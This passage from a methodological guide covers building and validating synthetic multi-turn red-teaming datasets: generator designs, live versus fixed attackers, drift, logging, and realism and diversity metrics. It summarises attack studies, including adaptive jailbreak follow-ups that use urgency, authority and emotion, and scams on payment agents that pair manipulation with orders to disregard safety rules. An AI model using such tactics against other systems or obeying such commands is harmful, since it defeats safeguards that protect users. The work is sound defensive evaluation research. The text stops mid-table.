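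In the human evaluation, five annotators judged whether 100 generated comments were harmful, and their majority vote was right for 96. They did not have to distinguish generated comments from human ones, so this evaluation did not measure realism either.

Lee and colleagues generated comments using abuse categories from an existing human dataset. Four detectors caught 31% of the generated comments on average, compared with 63% of the comments in the dataset. Lee and colleagues interpret the difference as a set of blind spots in the detectors. But they acknowledge that safety training may keep their generators from writing openly aggressive text, and milder comments are harder to detect. If so, drift toward milder text explains part of the difference. Human ratings of severity for both sets would help to separate the two explanations. The study covers only single comments, so it doesn't show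 whether a simulator keeps up its persona after a refusal.

### Fine-tuning a generator on human conversations

A developer can also train a model to write as users do. The training data are real conversations with the roles reversed, so the model learns to predict the user's next message from the conversation so far. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that models trained this way behave more like real users than assistants told to play one. These models reproduce general habits, such as how briefly people write and when they give up, but not the content of any particular seed, so the developer supplies that separately as a description of the user's intent.

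The method needs a lot of data. Gul and colleagues started with 3.2 million WildChat conversations and had 199,249 left after filtering. They used only the non-toxic part of WildChat, so their simulator learned how people ask for help and saw few if any attacks. A developer with a few hundred attack seeds would probably have to train a simulator on ordinary conversations first and then on the attacks. MHJ would be of little use for the second step because it leaves out the refusals, so a model can't learn from it how people respond to them.

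Simulators trained only to imitate users tend to repeat their instructions or their own earlier messages, start answering as the assistant, or end the conversation too soon. Gul and colleagues counted a conversation as valid if it avoided these errors, ended properly, covered at least 80% of the sub-goals and got past at least one of the three detection programs. The best earlier simulator produced valid conversations 14.1% of the time. Their own simulator, UserLM-2.0, did so 46.2% of the time after further training that rewarded staying on task and sounding human.

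That training also showed that a realism score can be misleading. When the researchers rewarded the simulator for fooling a fixed detector, the simulator learned within 75 training steps to write much longer messages in fewer turns. They then retrained the detector every 25 steps to keep up with the simulator. A developer who tunes a generator against a fixed realism score should expect the same problem.

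### Comparing the four designs

| Design | What it keeps | Cost beyond the seeds | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing examples | Potentially anything, without control over what | Very low | Near-copies and repeated details |
| Recombining approaches | Approaches, but not their natural mix or pace | Moderate: extraction, grouping and filtering | Unlikely combinations; requests that lose their point |
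| Playing a scenario | The goal, and as much of the plan as the description includes | A simulator message and a reply for every turn | Polite, complete and overly cooperative users |
| Fine-tuning | General habits of the people in the training data | High at first, then low | Repetition, role confusion and early endings |

Banerjee and colleagues estimate that generating a synthetic sample costs one to two cents, compared with $1.30 for a human-written one. They based the human figure on what Ganguli and colleagues paid crowdworkers. Half an hour of an expert's time would cost much more.

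Checking conversations can easily cost more than generating them. Lee and colleagues paid their annotators $12 an hour, so one minute of reading costs 20 cents, at least ten times the price of generating the conversation. If one candidate in ten is usable and a person reads each for a minute, every usable conversation costs about $2 in reading time. Paying crowdworkers to write the conversations would then be cheaper. Automatic filters avoid this expense but can change the attack success rate, as WildTeaming's did.

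Playing scenarios is the best starting point for a company that wants to know how often attacks by members of the public will succeed. The company can write one scenario per seed, which preserves the mix of goals. Random recombination doesn't preserve that mix, but it is better for finding failures that nobody has seen yet.

### Fixed transcripts and live exchanges

Whatever the design, the developer has to decide whether the attacker's messages stay fixed or respond to the tested model. In the bookshop example, suppose a synthetic customer asks version 2 of the assistant whether a novel ends happily. The assistant declines to say but offers to describe the characters. She accepts, and it describes everyone except the gardener. If her messages respond to the assistant's, she can then ask why it left him out.

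The developer then sends the same three messages to version 3. It declines the first request too, but offers a review without spoilers. In her second message, the customer asks it to describe an unspecified "them", and in her third she complains about an omission that never happened. Version 3 keeps the secret and passes, even though the attack stopped making sense after the first message.

The developer could instead give version 3 the old conversation, including version 2's replies, and score only its answer to the last message. The question about the gardener then makes sense, but version 3 has to continue from a mistake that it might not have made. (This is impossible with MHJ, which contains no model replies.)

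A live generator would adapt to version 3's offer. It might accept the review and then ask which character the reviewers found unconvincing as a villain. That attack is coherent, but it differs from the one version 2 faced. If version 3 gives away the ending, it may be the weaker assistant, or the question about reviewers may be more effective than the one about the gardener.

Some methods generate only the user messages at first, without any responses. *TurnWise* (2026) describes making training data by having a model write several user messages independently from one seed prompt, then placing them in sequence before the original prompt. This is a reasonable way to teach a model to handle long conversations, but a simulated attack made this way would lack what makes a conversation dangerous, because no message would depend on the reply before it.

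In *MultiTurnPSB*, Sheoran and Hao (2026) measured how much adapting to the model's replies affects an attack's success. They started with 466 medical questions that could lead a chatbot to give harmful answers, and followed each with three messages meant to make the model less cautious. In the fixed version, GPT-4o-mini wrote the follow-ups in advance, appealing to urgency, then authority, then emotion. In a second version, it kept that order but reworded each message after seeing the reply. In the live version, it chose its own tactics. GPT-4.1-mini's responses to the fourth message were unsafe 58.6% of the time in the fixed version, 59.7% in the second and 78.8% in the live version.

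Rewording therefore added about one percentage point, and letting the attacker choose its own tactics added another 19. The live attacker was also explicitly told to find and exploit the model's defences, so the choice of tactics may not account for all 19 points. This attacker was fairly crude, and about half of its first follow-ups only restated the request, but a developer who tested only with fixed transcripts would still have underestimated what it could do.

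Comparisons between models are harder to interpret. Facing the same live attacker, GPT-4.1-mini went from 34.8% unsafe responses on the first message to 78.8% on the fourth, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 31.8% to 4.1%. Given the size of the gap, Claude Sonnet was very probably more robust against this attacker, but the two models no longer faced the same attacks after the first message. Live success rates also depend on the attacker as well as the tested model. When Sheoran and Hao had Claude Sonnet write the attacks on itself, 49% of its responses to the second message were unsafe, compared with 28% when GPT-4o-mini wrote them.

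Hu and colleagues compromise by planning the user's messages in advance and having an attacking model rewrite each one to fit the conversation so far. This tests every model against the same plan while keeping the messages coherent. But the method resembles Sheoran and Hao's reworded version, which did hardly better than fixed messages, so it probably also understates what an attacker without a set plan can achieve.

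Live tests have more conditions to control. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that comparisons of attack methods often let one method send more messages, restart more often or be scored by a more lenient judge, and it holds these conditions fixed in its own tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) asks researchers to report the maximum number of turns, whether the attacker sees hidden signals from the safeguards, and whether each trial starts a new conversation. Researchers should also state whether one harmful reply counts as success or the attacker has to complete the whole task.

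Human attackers also adapt to the assistant's replies, so the developer should base its main estimate of attack success on live conversations. Fixed transcripts are still useful for comparing two versions of the same assistant if the developer records the first message that no longer fits the conversation. Scoring each version on the other's live conversations, with the old replies left in place, would show whether one version had just faced easier attacks.

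### Where drift enters

A generator can refuse to write some of the attacks. In Lee and colleagues' abusive setting, GPT-4o at first refused every request, Llama refused about half, and DeepSeek-Llama refused 11%. After the researchers changed the instructions, GPT-4o still refused 43.5%. If a generator refuses some topics more often than others, the finished set will contain too few conversations on those topics, even when the seeds had the right mix.

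Refusals do more damage when they stay in the data. Acting as the attacker, Claude Sonnet refused to write 8% of the second messages, 32% of the third and 54% of the fourth, and Sheoran and Hao's system sent these refusals to the tested model as if the user had written them. The tested model gave unsafe responses to 33.7% of all fourth messages, including the refusals. If none of the refusals drew an unsafe response, about 73% of the genuine attacks among the fourth messages succeeded. Sheoran and Hao rightly discard the results for the third and fourth messages.

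Generated messages are also more polite and tidier than human ones. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), politeness markers like "please" appeared in 39.2% of simulated users' messages and 19.9% of human users' messages. The conversations had similar numbers of turns and words per turn, so checking length alone would have missed the difference. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) likewise found that real users were more direct and more confrontational when a service had failed them. In customer-service conversations from *TRACER* (2026), simulated users were judged non-human because, among other reasons, their messages lacked typos and fragments and gave too much information at once. For the two commercial model families, the lack of human imperfections was a reason in at least 93.8% of cases.

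None of these three comparisons involved attacks, and an attacker may have good reason to be polite. Jiang and colleagues list a polite tone among their 35 approaches. A generator that is polite by default is therefore a worse problem for a red-teaming set, because it adds that approach to every conversation.

Repeated details in the generated conversations come mainly from the examples given to the generator. Feeding accepted conversations back in as new examples makes the repetition worse, because the generator then imitates its own earlier output. It helps somewhat to limit how often each seed appears and to remove incidental details, such as a mention of a brother, from some copies of a seed.

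The original intent can disappear during rewriting. For example, a simulated bookshop customer who is meant to find out the murderer's name may end up only discussing detective fiction. Gul and colleagues warn that a simulator that leaves out part of its task can make an assistant appear to fail. In red teaming, this error usually makes the tested model appear to succeed, because an abandoned attack looks like a successful defence. The developer should therefore check separately whether the attacker pursued the goal and whether the model gave in.

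Translating a request can change its meaning. For Italian and German, *Multi-SFT* (2026) used English red-teaming prompts as seeds and had a model write culturally appropriate questions in the new language, which language experts helped check. This avoids requests that make no sense outside the United States, but the Italian question is no longer the same as the English one. For another part of the collection, the researchers divided 520 harmful prompts into five blocks of 104 and gave each language a different block. This prevents overlap between languages, but it also means that a difference in success rates between German and Spanish could come from the requests instead of the language.

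Generated comments may also lack variety in languages other than English. In Lee and colleagues' test on non-English threads, the comments Llama wrote without personas had an entropy of 0.65 bits, equivalent to fewer than two equally common types. Adding personas raised it to 1.91 bits, or nearly four types.

### What to log

For each synthetic conversation, the developer should record which seeds the generator saw and the generator's exact version. A product name is not enough, because a company can change the model behind it. Banerjee and colleagues used only models with downloadable weights, partly so that no update could alter the generator during their study. The developer should also record the version of the instructions, the language, the turn limit and the settings that control randomness. For live exchanges, the record should include the version of the tested model and every reply.

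The developer should keep the original text alongside any edited version, with the editor's name and the reason for the edit. If a person corrects a generated message so that it fits the previous reply, later readers need to know that the original did not fit. The developer can restrict access to the instructions and attacks, as with the seed text.

Rejected outputs are the part that developers are most likely to throw away. Suppose the bookshop requests 200 conversations, half from seeds in which customers claim to have read the book and half from seeds in which they claim to be checking that it is suitable for a child. The log might give these invented totals:

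| Outcome | Claims to have read the book | Claims to be checking for a child |
|---|---|---|
| Generator refused | 1 | 34 |
| Conversation lost the goal | 9 | 14 |
| Near-copy of another conversation | 22 | 8 |
| Kept | 68 | 44 |
| Total requested | 100 | 100 |

The shop asked for equal numbers of the two approaches, but the finished set is split 61% to 39%. Most of the imbalance comes from refusals. The shop would not know this if it had saved only the 112 conversations it kept. It could use another generator to produce the missing conversations. It should then label every conversation by generator, since Sheoran and Hao's two attackers differed by 21 points against the same model.

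## Checking whether the generated conversations resemble human ones

The log accounts for every conversation the bookshop kept or lost, but it doesn't show whether the remaining 112 read like something a customer would write. Developers often check this by having someone rate conversations one at a time. For *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for simulating users, two graduate students rated user messages from 150 conversations per use case on three-point scales for human-likeness, coherence and consistency with the user's goal.

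Suppose a member of the shop's staff does the same. In the first conversation the customer says "please", as some real customers do, so it gets full marks. So do all the others, although 90% of the generated customers say "please" and only 20% of the real ones do. Each score is correct, because each conversation could have come from a real customer, but scoring them one at a time can't show that too many of the generated customers say "please".

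Simulated users' messages can be believable individually but unrealistic as a group. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), people wrote an average of 9.2 words per turn, while an ordinary simulator wrote 54.6. The simulator's politeness rate was 0.50, compared with 0.15 for people.

Using ratings to filter the generated conversations does further damage. People sometimes write baffling messages, so if raters give low marks to anything baffling, the filter will remove conversations that resemble those messages and make the set even more uniform.

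### Measuring the distance between two sets

The alternative is to compare the sets as wholes. For anything that falls into categories, such as the approach a customer takes, the simplest measure is total variation distance. The developer takes the difference between the two sets' shares in each category, ignores the signs, adds the differences and halves the total:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*c*) − *Q*(*c*)|

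Suppose that 50% of the shop's real customers ask outright who the murderer is, 30% claim to have read the book and 20% claim to be checking it for a child. In the generated set, the shares are 20%, 60% and 20%. The differences are 30, 30 and 0 percentage points, and the distance is half their sum, or 0.3. This means 30% of the generated conversations would have to switch approach for the sets to match. The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the sets have no category in common.

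This measure suits message counts badly because it treats three messages and four as no more alike than three and forty. Wasserstein distance accounts for the size of the gap by measuring the average amount the values in one set would have to change to match the other. For two lists of equal length, the developer sorts both, pairs the values from smallest to largest and averages the gaps. If three human conversations contain 2, 3 and 7 messages and three generated ones contain 4 each, the gaps are 2, 1 and 3, so the distance is 2 messages. Comparing the averages would miss this difference because both sets average 4 messages.

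Used this way, both measures compare one feature at a time. A generated set could match human conversations on politeness and on length but miss how the two are related. For instance, real customers might get ruder as their messages get shorter, while generated customers do not.

### The classifier test

A classifier can compare human and generated conversations on all their features at once. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. The developer takes equal numbers of human and generated conversations, labels each with its origin, shuffles them and splits them into two parts, keeping conversations from the same seed in the same part. The developer then trains a classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the other. If both sets came from the same source, no classifier could do better than guessing, so its accuracy would stay near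 50%. For *n* test conversations, the accuracy of guessing has a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*).

With 100 test conversations, the standard deviation of accuracy under guessing is 5 percentage points. An accuracy of 62% is then 2.4 standard deviations above chance, and guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time. No classifier's average accuracy can exceed ½ + TV/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the human and generated conversations. In the bookshop example, a classifier that used only the approach could be right at most 65% of the time. If a classifier's true accuracy were 62%, the distance between whole conversations would be at least 0.24.

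The test is sensitive to any kind of difference, whether or not it affects how often attacks succeed. Lopez-Paz and Oquab therefore suggest looking at the examples the classifier labelled most confidently. If it relied on curly quotation marks, the developer can correct them and rerun the test. A difference in how customers respond to a refusal would be a more serious fault in the generator.

An accuracy near 50% doesn't establish that the generated conversations resemble human ones, since a poor classifier or a small test set can also produce it. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that classifier-based tests are unsuitable for small datasets because they use part of the sample for training. If a classifier's true accuracy is 55%, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's power formula gives the test about a 26% chance of detecting the difference from 50% with 100 test examples,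 and about a 94% chance with 1,000, at the usual 5% significance level.

### How much people differ from one another

To interpret a distance, the developer needs to know how far apart two sets of human conversations would be. Suppose the shop randomly splits 100 human conversations with the mix of approaches above into two halves of 50. The expected total variation distance between the halves is about 0.11. A distance of 0.11 between 50 human and 50 generated conversations would therefore be no evidence of drift, while 0.3 would be strong evidence.

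The shop should repeat the split several hundred times and count how often two human halves differ as much as the human and generated sets do. Both comparisons need samples of the same size, because small samples differ more by chance. Splitting by author is better here too, because the baseline then includes real differences between people.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) used a baseline of this kind on WildChat in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They matched each of 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations with one in which a different person had a similar goal. They also gave the original goals to 24 simulators. A language model described each user's behavior, such as how they made requests and responded to the assistant. The researchers sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters and compared the share of descriptions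 in each cluster using Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure that is zero when two distributions are identical.

| Comparison with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Closest simulator | 0.246 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.411 (UserLM-8b) |

The closest simulators were therefore about 9 and 20 times as far from people as people were from one another. The writing figure may understate the gap for UserLM-8b, because that model was trained on WildChat conversations that overlap with the ones in the test.

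Mehri and colleagues also compared the raw conversations instead of the descriptions. All the simulators then looked close to people, because the real and simulated conversations shared topics and vocabulary. The same could easily happen with attacks. If the customers in a seed and a generated conversation both ask about the same murderer, a general measure of text similarity will score the conversations as alike even if one customer tries coaxing and the other gives up after the first refusal.

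Most of the simulators also behaved like one another, so similar attacks from two generators are poor evidence that people would produce them too. Mixing simulators with complementary behavior brought the combined set closer to human conversations than either simulator alone.

### Eight ways in which simulated users differ

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, applied the same idea feature by feature. Their framework, REALSIM, compares users on eight dimensions:

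- what users ask for (intent) and how they react to answers (feedback)
- the emotions they express, the personal details they disclose and what they seem to know
- the length, language and errors of their messages

The researchers selected about 1,000 English conversations from WildChat and the LMSYS log in which a person spent at least four turns on one task. These covered 16 domains, from computer hardware to songwriting, with 50 to 95 conversations in each. A model summarised each conversation as a scenario of fewer than 20 words, such as writing a résumé for an accounting job. Seven simulators then played the user in these scenarios, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant.

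One of the seven was UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages. The other six were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3, each with two personas. The generic persona was a human user, while the informed one fitted the scenario, such as a newly diagnosed adult for a conversation about diabetes. The table gives total variation distances from real users on a scale from 0 to 100.

| User | Turns | Words per conversation | Intent | Feedback | Personal details |
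|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 7.01 | 150 | – | – | – |
| UserLM | 7.43 | 90 | 9.9 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic | 7.01 | 418 | 28.3 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, informed | 6.34 | 524 | 29.6 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 5.03 | 659 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, informed | 7.01 | 2,102 | 14.9 | 27.3 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 4.32 | 309 | 23.8 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3, informed | 5.23 | 412 | 23.2 | 25.4 | 89.0 |

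The simulated users wrote between 90 and 2,102 words per conversation, compared with 150 for real people. For generic GPT-4o-mini, the Wasserstein distance in words was 267.8, almost exactly the difference between the two averages. This means the simulator was wordier at nearly every point in the range, and even its tersest users wrote more than the tersest people. Its average number of turns matched people's to two decimal places, but the distributions still differed, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.91 turns.

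No simulator was closest to people on every dimension. GPT-5.2 with an informed persona was closest in the emotions it expressed (a distance of 2.1) but furthest in length and personal details. Averaging the dimensions into one realism score would hide this difference. For all three models, the informed persona increased the word count and the distance in personal details. Lee and colleagues found that personas made generated comments more varied, but these results suggest that the added detail can also make generated conversations less like human ones.

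Liu and colleagues conclude that simulated users cause less friction than human ones. They praise the chatbot more, express joy more often and volunteer more about their relationships and plans. Most also make fewer grammatical errors. Testing a chatbot on such users gives it little exposure to people who are dissatisfied or leave things out, so the results may be too optimistic. This is an inference from the users' behaviour, as the study did not measure whether chatbots served the simulated users better.

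The differences also varied by domain. In conversations about job applications, people mostly asked the chatbot to write or edit something, while GPT-4o-mini asked how to do it. UserLM behaved most like people overall but tended not to mention the former clients and coworkers who appear in real job applications. A generator used for red-teaming may therefore imitate fraud attempts well but imitate attempts to extract personal data badly.

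Some of the measured differences may have other causes. The real users had talked to many different models and the simulated ones only to GPT-4o-mini, so they were responding to different replies. The researchers also made simulators continue for at least four turns and stopped them after ten, which limits how much their conversation lengths could differ from the human ones. A GPT-5 model labelled intent, feedback and personal details. On 90 conversations that humans had also labelled, its intent labels had a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.88. The table of distances doesn't compare one set of human conversations with another. With about 7,000 user turns in each set and eight equally common categories, chance alone would put two sets roughly two points apart, or somewhat more because turns in the same conversation are related. The large distances in the table are well above that.

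### What happens to the measured success rate

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how outcomes differ between simulated and human users. They used 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles airline and shop customers normally played by a simulator. They had 451 people play the customers instead, in three separate groups that each covered all the tasks, and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent (GPT-5.2) and the tasks stayed the same.

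The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people, and Zhou and colleagues describe these simulators as an "easy mode" for the agent. For example, a person returning an air purifier typed only a name and a postcode when asked for identification, while GPT-4o replied in full sentences and explained that it couldn't remember the order number. When the agent made mistakes, people became curt or repeated themselves, while simulators were more likely to politely suggest something else.

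The four simulators trained specifically to imitate people or play roles all gave lower success rates than human users did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor instruction-following rather than to greater realism, and the simulators' low scores on the study's other measures support that explanation. Simulated users can therefore make the measured success rate either too high or too low, even when they play ordinary customers.

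To summarise how closely a simulator resembles people, the researchers built the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores. Four cover behaviour: communication style, how users give information, how they handle clarification and how they react to errors. Each of these averages several features, and each feature gets the score

100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

where *M* is the simulator's average and *H* is the human one. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3% of theirs, so it scores about 48 for politeness. The fifth score compares the agent's success with the simulator and with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares the ratings that simulators and people gave the agent afterwards.

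The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while the groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. This human baseline is useful because without it a reader might take 100 as the realistic target. One weakness of the behavioural scores is that they compare averages. A simulator whose users were all polite in exactly 15.3% of their turns would get a perfect score for politeness, although real customers vary widely.

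The fifth score is the closest to an attack success rate, and it doesn't always agree with the others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 26.4 for communication style and 60.3 overall, yet its average gap in agent success was 0.081, the same as the gap between groups of people. GPT-5.1 resembled people much more, scoring 73.5 overall, but its gap was 0.172. A simulator that resembles people less overall can therefore still produce a more accurate success rate.

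The index was also hard to raise by changing the instructions. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration, it became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks, and its gap in agent success rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

Some of the 14-point difference between people and the most generous simulator may come from simulators following scripts more closely. τ-bench counts a task as successful if the shop's or airline's database ends up in the expected state. Someone playing a role may stray from the script and accept a different refund, and the task then counts as failed even though the agent did as it was told. People also judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this test to be successful, and 33% of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only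 partly successful.

### Why another study finds simulators useful

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations from 107 crowdworkers. In each conversation, a worker used one of nine assistants to solve a mathematics problem or write a document, then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. The researchers then had GPT-4o play the users and a model rate the assistants in the simulated conversations.

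Dou and colleagues judge a simulator by whether the assistants that people rate highly also get high ratings with it. They grouped the conversations by assistant and by difficulty or document type, then used Spearman's correlation to measure how well the two rankings agreed (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). The simulator reached 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for documents when it had only basic information about the user and the task and was told to reason before each message. With a detailed profile of each user, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70, at less than 3% of the cost of human evaluation.

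This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' result, because a simulator can rank systems correctly even if it gets every success rate wrong. Suppose three versions of the bookshop's assistant give away the ending to 10%, 20% and 30% of real customers, and to 40%, 50% and 60% of simulated ones. The rankings agree, so the shop could safely use the simulator to choose the best version. But if it reported that 40% of attacks on that version succeed, it would be giving four times the real rate.

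The correlations are also somewhat easier to achieve than they look. In document writing, people gave similar ratings to all the assistants except two small Phi-3 models, so much of the agreement there may come from separating two weak assistants from seven better ones. The researchers also derived each profile from the real conversation that the simulator was about to imitate, but a developer who wants to simulate new attackers has no such conversation.

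The profiles made the messages more realistic. In mathematics, people wrote 15.5 words per message, the simulator without a profile wrote 89.5, and the best simulator with a profile wrote 23.5. In document writing, the figures were 32.6, 123.9 and 58.2.

### From ordinary users to attackers

Almost all the people in these studies were trying to get a task done with a chatbot's help. REALSIM uses the LMSYS log and only the non-toxic part of WildChat. The other two studies asked people to book flights, return purchases, solve problems and write documents.

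The same comparison methods work for attacks too. The differences in style probably carry over as well, since the same kinds of model would write the attacks, and their messages would again be long, tidy and polite. The effect of these differences on the attack success rate is much less clear. A cooperative customer makes the agent's job easier, but the tested model fails when an attacker gets what they want, so a cooperative attacker may make the model look better instead of worse.

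A simulated attacker would understate the attack success rate if it politely accepted a refusal and moved on, or if it revealed its whole goal in the first message, as simulators tend to do with ordinary requests. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) provides indirect evidence that cooperation matters. It reports that agents did significantly worse when researchers made simulated users uncooperative in four different ways. But those users still had ordinary goals, so agents that did worse with them wouldn't necessarily give in to an uncooperative attacker.

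Other features of generated attacks could make the measured success rate too high. A language model can write fluent excuses and keep retrying when a person might give up. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analyses 214,271 attempts by users of a platform for attacking language models. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. But only 5.2% of users automated anything, and they were probably more skilled than the rest. Automation there can also mean trying many variations quickly rather than holding a more persuasive conversation. The gap of about 22 points is therefore a reason to suspect that persistent attackers succeed more often, but it isn't an estimate of how much simulated attackers overstate the human success rate.

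The ranking of models may be less stable under attack than it was in SimulatorArena. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that can spend their users' money. People spent about an hour planning each scam, and GPT-5.4 played the scammer, adapting to the agent's replies. On the Chinese tasks, the scams succeeded 18.1% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 35.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6. When the same scammer also gave the agent blunt commands, such as an order to disregard its safety rules, the success rate rose to 68.8% against GPT-5.4 but fell to 15.6% against Opus 4.6.

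One change in the attacker's manner reversed the ranking of the two models. If generated attackers are blunter or subtler than human ones, a comparison based on them could pick the wrong model. He and colleagues had a model conduct all of these conversations, so their results don't show which version is closer to what a human scammer would do. The studies of ordinary users also don't show whether simulated attackers persist, change tactics and give up as people do. A developer has to check this for each generator, partly by having people read the conversations.

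### A comparison by readers who don't know the source

Readers who judge the generated conversations should know what genuine ones look like. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) simulated witnesses for legal questioning and had experts assess simulated and authentic testimony without knowing which was which. It also tested the simulated witnesses under pressure. When a questioner directly asked cooperative witnesses to accept blame, they avoided a full admission in 297 of 300 cases. A similar test for attacks would be to refuse a simulated attacker's request and check whether it keeps trying about as often as people do.

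Dou and colleagues showed a judge one real and one simulated conversation and asked which contained the real person. Their judge, GPT-4o, saw each pair in both orders, because such judges can favour one position. A developer could use this format with human readers as follows.

1. Take human conversations that the generator never received, by authors who are absent from the generation set. Pair each with a generated conversation that has the same goal and the same version of the tested model, so that the assistant's replies don't give the answer away.
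2. Replace names and fix the layout in the same way on both sides, but leave spelling mistakes alone.
3. Choose readers who have seen many human attacks and had no part in generating the new ones. Warn them about the content and limit how much they read in a day.
4. Show the pairs in random order. Ask the readers which conversation is human, how sure they are and which words decided it.
5. Show three packs of ten conversations, two by different groups of people and one generated, and ask which pack is the odd one out. Repetition that is invisible in a single pair often becomes obvious here. A guesser picks the generated pack a third of the time.
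6. Turn the readers' reasons into features that can be counted, such as whether the attacker complains after a refusal. Measure them on conversations the readers haven't seen, and compare the distances with those between two groups of people.

Suppose the shop's readers go through 60 pairs. If they guessed, they would get 37 or more right less than 5% of the time, so a score of 37 would be fairly good evidence that the generated conversations stand out. A score of 33, or 55%, would not be enough to conclude that the conversations pass as human, because the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 68%. Readers who could pick out the human conversation 60% of the time in the long run would still score below 37 in more than half of such tests. The shop should report the score with its interval and the number of pairs.

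Even a result close to 50% on many more pairs would not show that the generated conversations resemble those of the target population, because readers compared them with the seeds, which may themselves differ from that population. It also wouldn't show how many kinds of attack the set covers, and the tested model might still recognise conversations as artificial when people don't.

It also doesn't show that the two sets succeed equally often. Readers may miss a small difference in wording that strongly affects the tested model, or notice a difference in punctuation that doesn't affect it. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. For the bookshop, that would mean asking some customers to try to make the current assistant reveal the endings, and counting how many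 succeed.

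## Checking variety and coverage

Besides realism, a developer needs to check the generated set's variety and coverage. Variety is how much the generated conversations differ from one another, which can be measured without human data. Coverage is how many of the attack types people use appear in the set, so measuring it requires the held-out human conversations.

### Four measures of variety

Mean pairwise distance is the cosine distance between the embeddings of two conversations, averaged over every pair in the dataset. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine distance is 0 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

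Self-BLEU, which Lee and colleagues used to test personas, measures repeated wording. BLEU scores a text by how many of its short phrases also appear in a group of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each conversation against all the others and averages the results. Scores are comparable only if they use the same maximum phrase length. *Texygen* (2018), which introduced the measure, reports that one model's output scored 0.916 for phrases of up to two words and 0.408 for phrases of up to five. Self-BLEU also misses paraphrases, because two customers who claim in different words to have read the book may share hardly any phrases.

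For the Vendi score, Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed the idea of an effective number of species from ecology. The score works like the effective number of types in Lee and colleagues' results, but it doesn't require sorting the conversations into types first. To apply this to *n* conversations, the developer makes a table of the similarity between every two of them, with 1 for identical ones, and divides it by *n*. The eigenvalues *λ* of this table are never negative and add up to 1, so they behave like the shares of the species. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

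exp(−Σ *λ*ᵢ log *λ*ᵢ)

A set of *n* completely different conversations scores *n*, and a set of identical ones scores 1.

The simplest measure is the number of distinct goals. The developer removes exact copies, keeps one conversation from each group of near-copies, labels the attacker's goal in each remaining conversation, and counts the distinct labels. The result depends on how similar two conversations must be to count as near-copies. Larger sets also tend to contain more goals, so comparisons need samples of equal size. The number of near-copies is worth recording too, because near-copies make a set less informative than its size suggests.

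For example, a set might contain four generated bookshop conversations. In two of them the customer claims to have read the book and only the title differs, so their similarity is 0.8. In the third she claims to be checking the book for a child, and in the fourth she asks outright who the murderer is. If every other pair has a similarity of 0, one pair is 0.2 apart and five pairs are 1 apart, so the mean distance is 5.2/6 = 0.87. The eigenvalues are (1 + 0.8)/4 = 0.45, (1 − 0.8)/4 = 0.05, and 0.25 twice, so the Vendi score is exp(1.20) = 3.3. If the two similar conversations were exact copies, the mean distance would fall only to 0.83, but the Vendi score would fall to 2.8.

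Mean distance also levels off as a set becomes more varied. In a large set with *m* equally common and completely different types, it equals 1 − 1/*m*. Going from 10 to 20 types doubles the Vendi score but raises mean distance only from 0.90 to 0.95.

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 diversity measures that use embeddings. Su and colleagues built series of five datasets in which only one thing increased: the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread across them, or how different the categories were. They checked whether each measure put the five datasets in the right order. On sentences from Wikipedia, the average rank correlation with the right order was 0.88 for the best measure, Graph Entropy, and 0.77 for the Vendi score. The correlation for mean pairwise distance was only about half as high as on simulated data, and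 they advise against using it, though its performance varied with the embedding model. They tested only single sentences, so the measures may rank differently on whole conversations.

Rare attacks need care because they barely affect most averages. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) describes versions that let users adjust how sensitive the score is to how common each item is. It recommends a low setting for measuring diversity, which gives rare items more weight, and the highest setting for detecting duplicates.

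### How a varied set can miss the commonest attack

Suppose the bookshop compares its held-out human conversations with the output of a new generator. To keep the arithmetic simple, it treats two conversations as identical if they use the same approach and as completely different if they don't.

| | Human | Generated |
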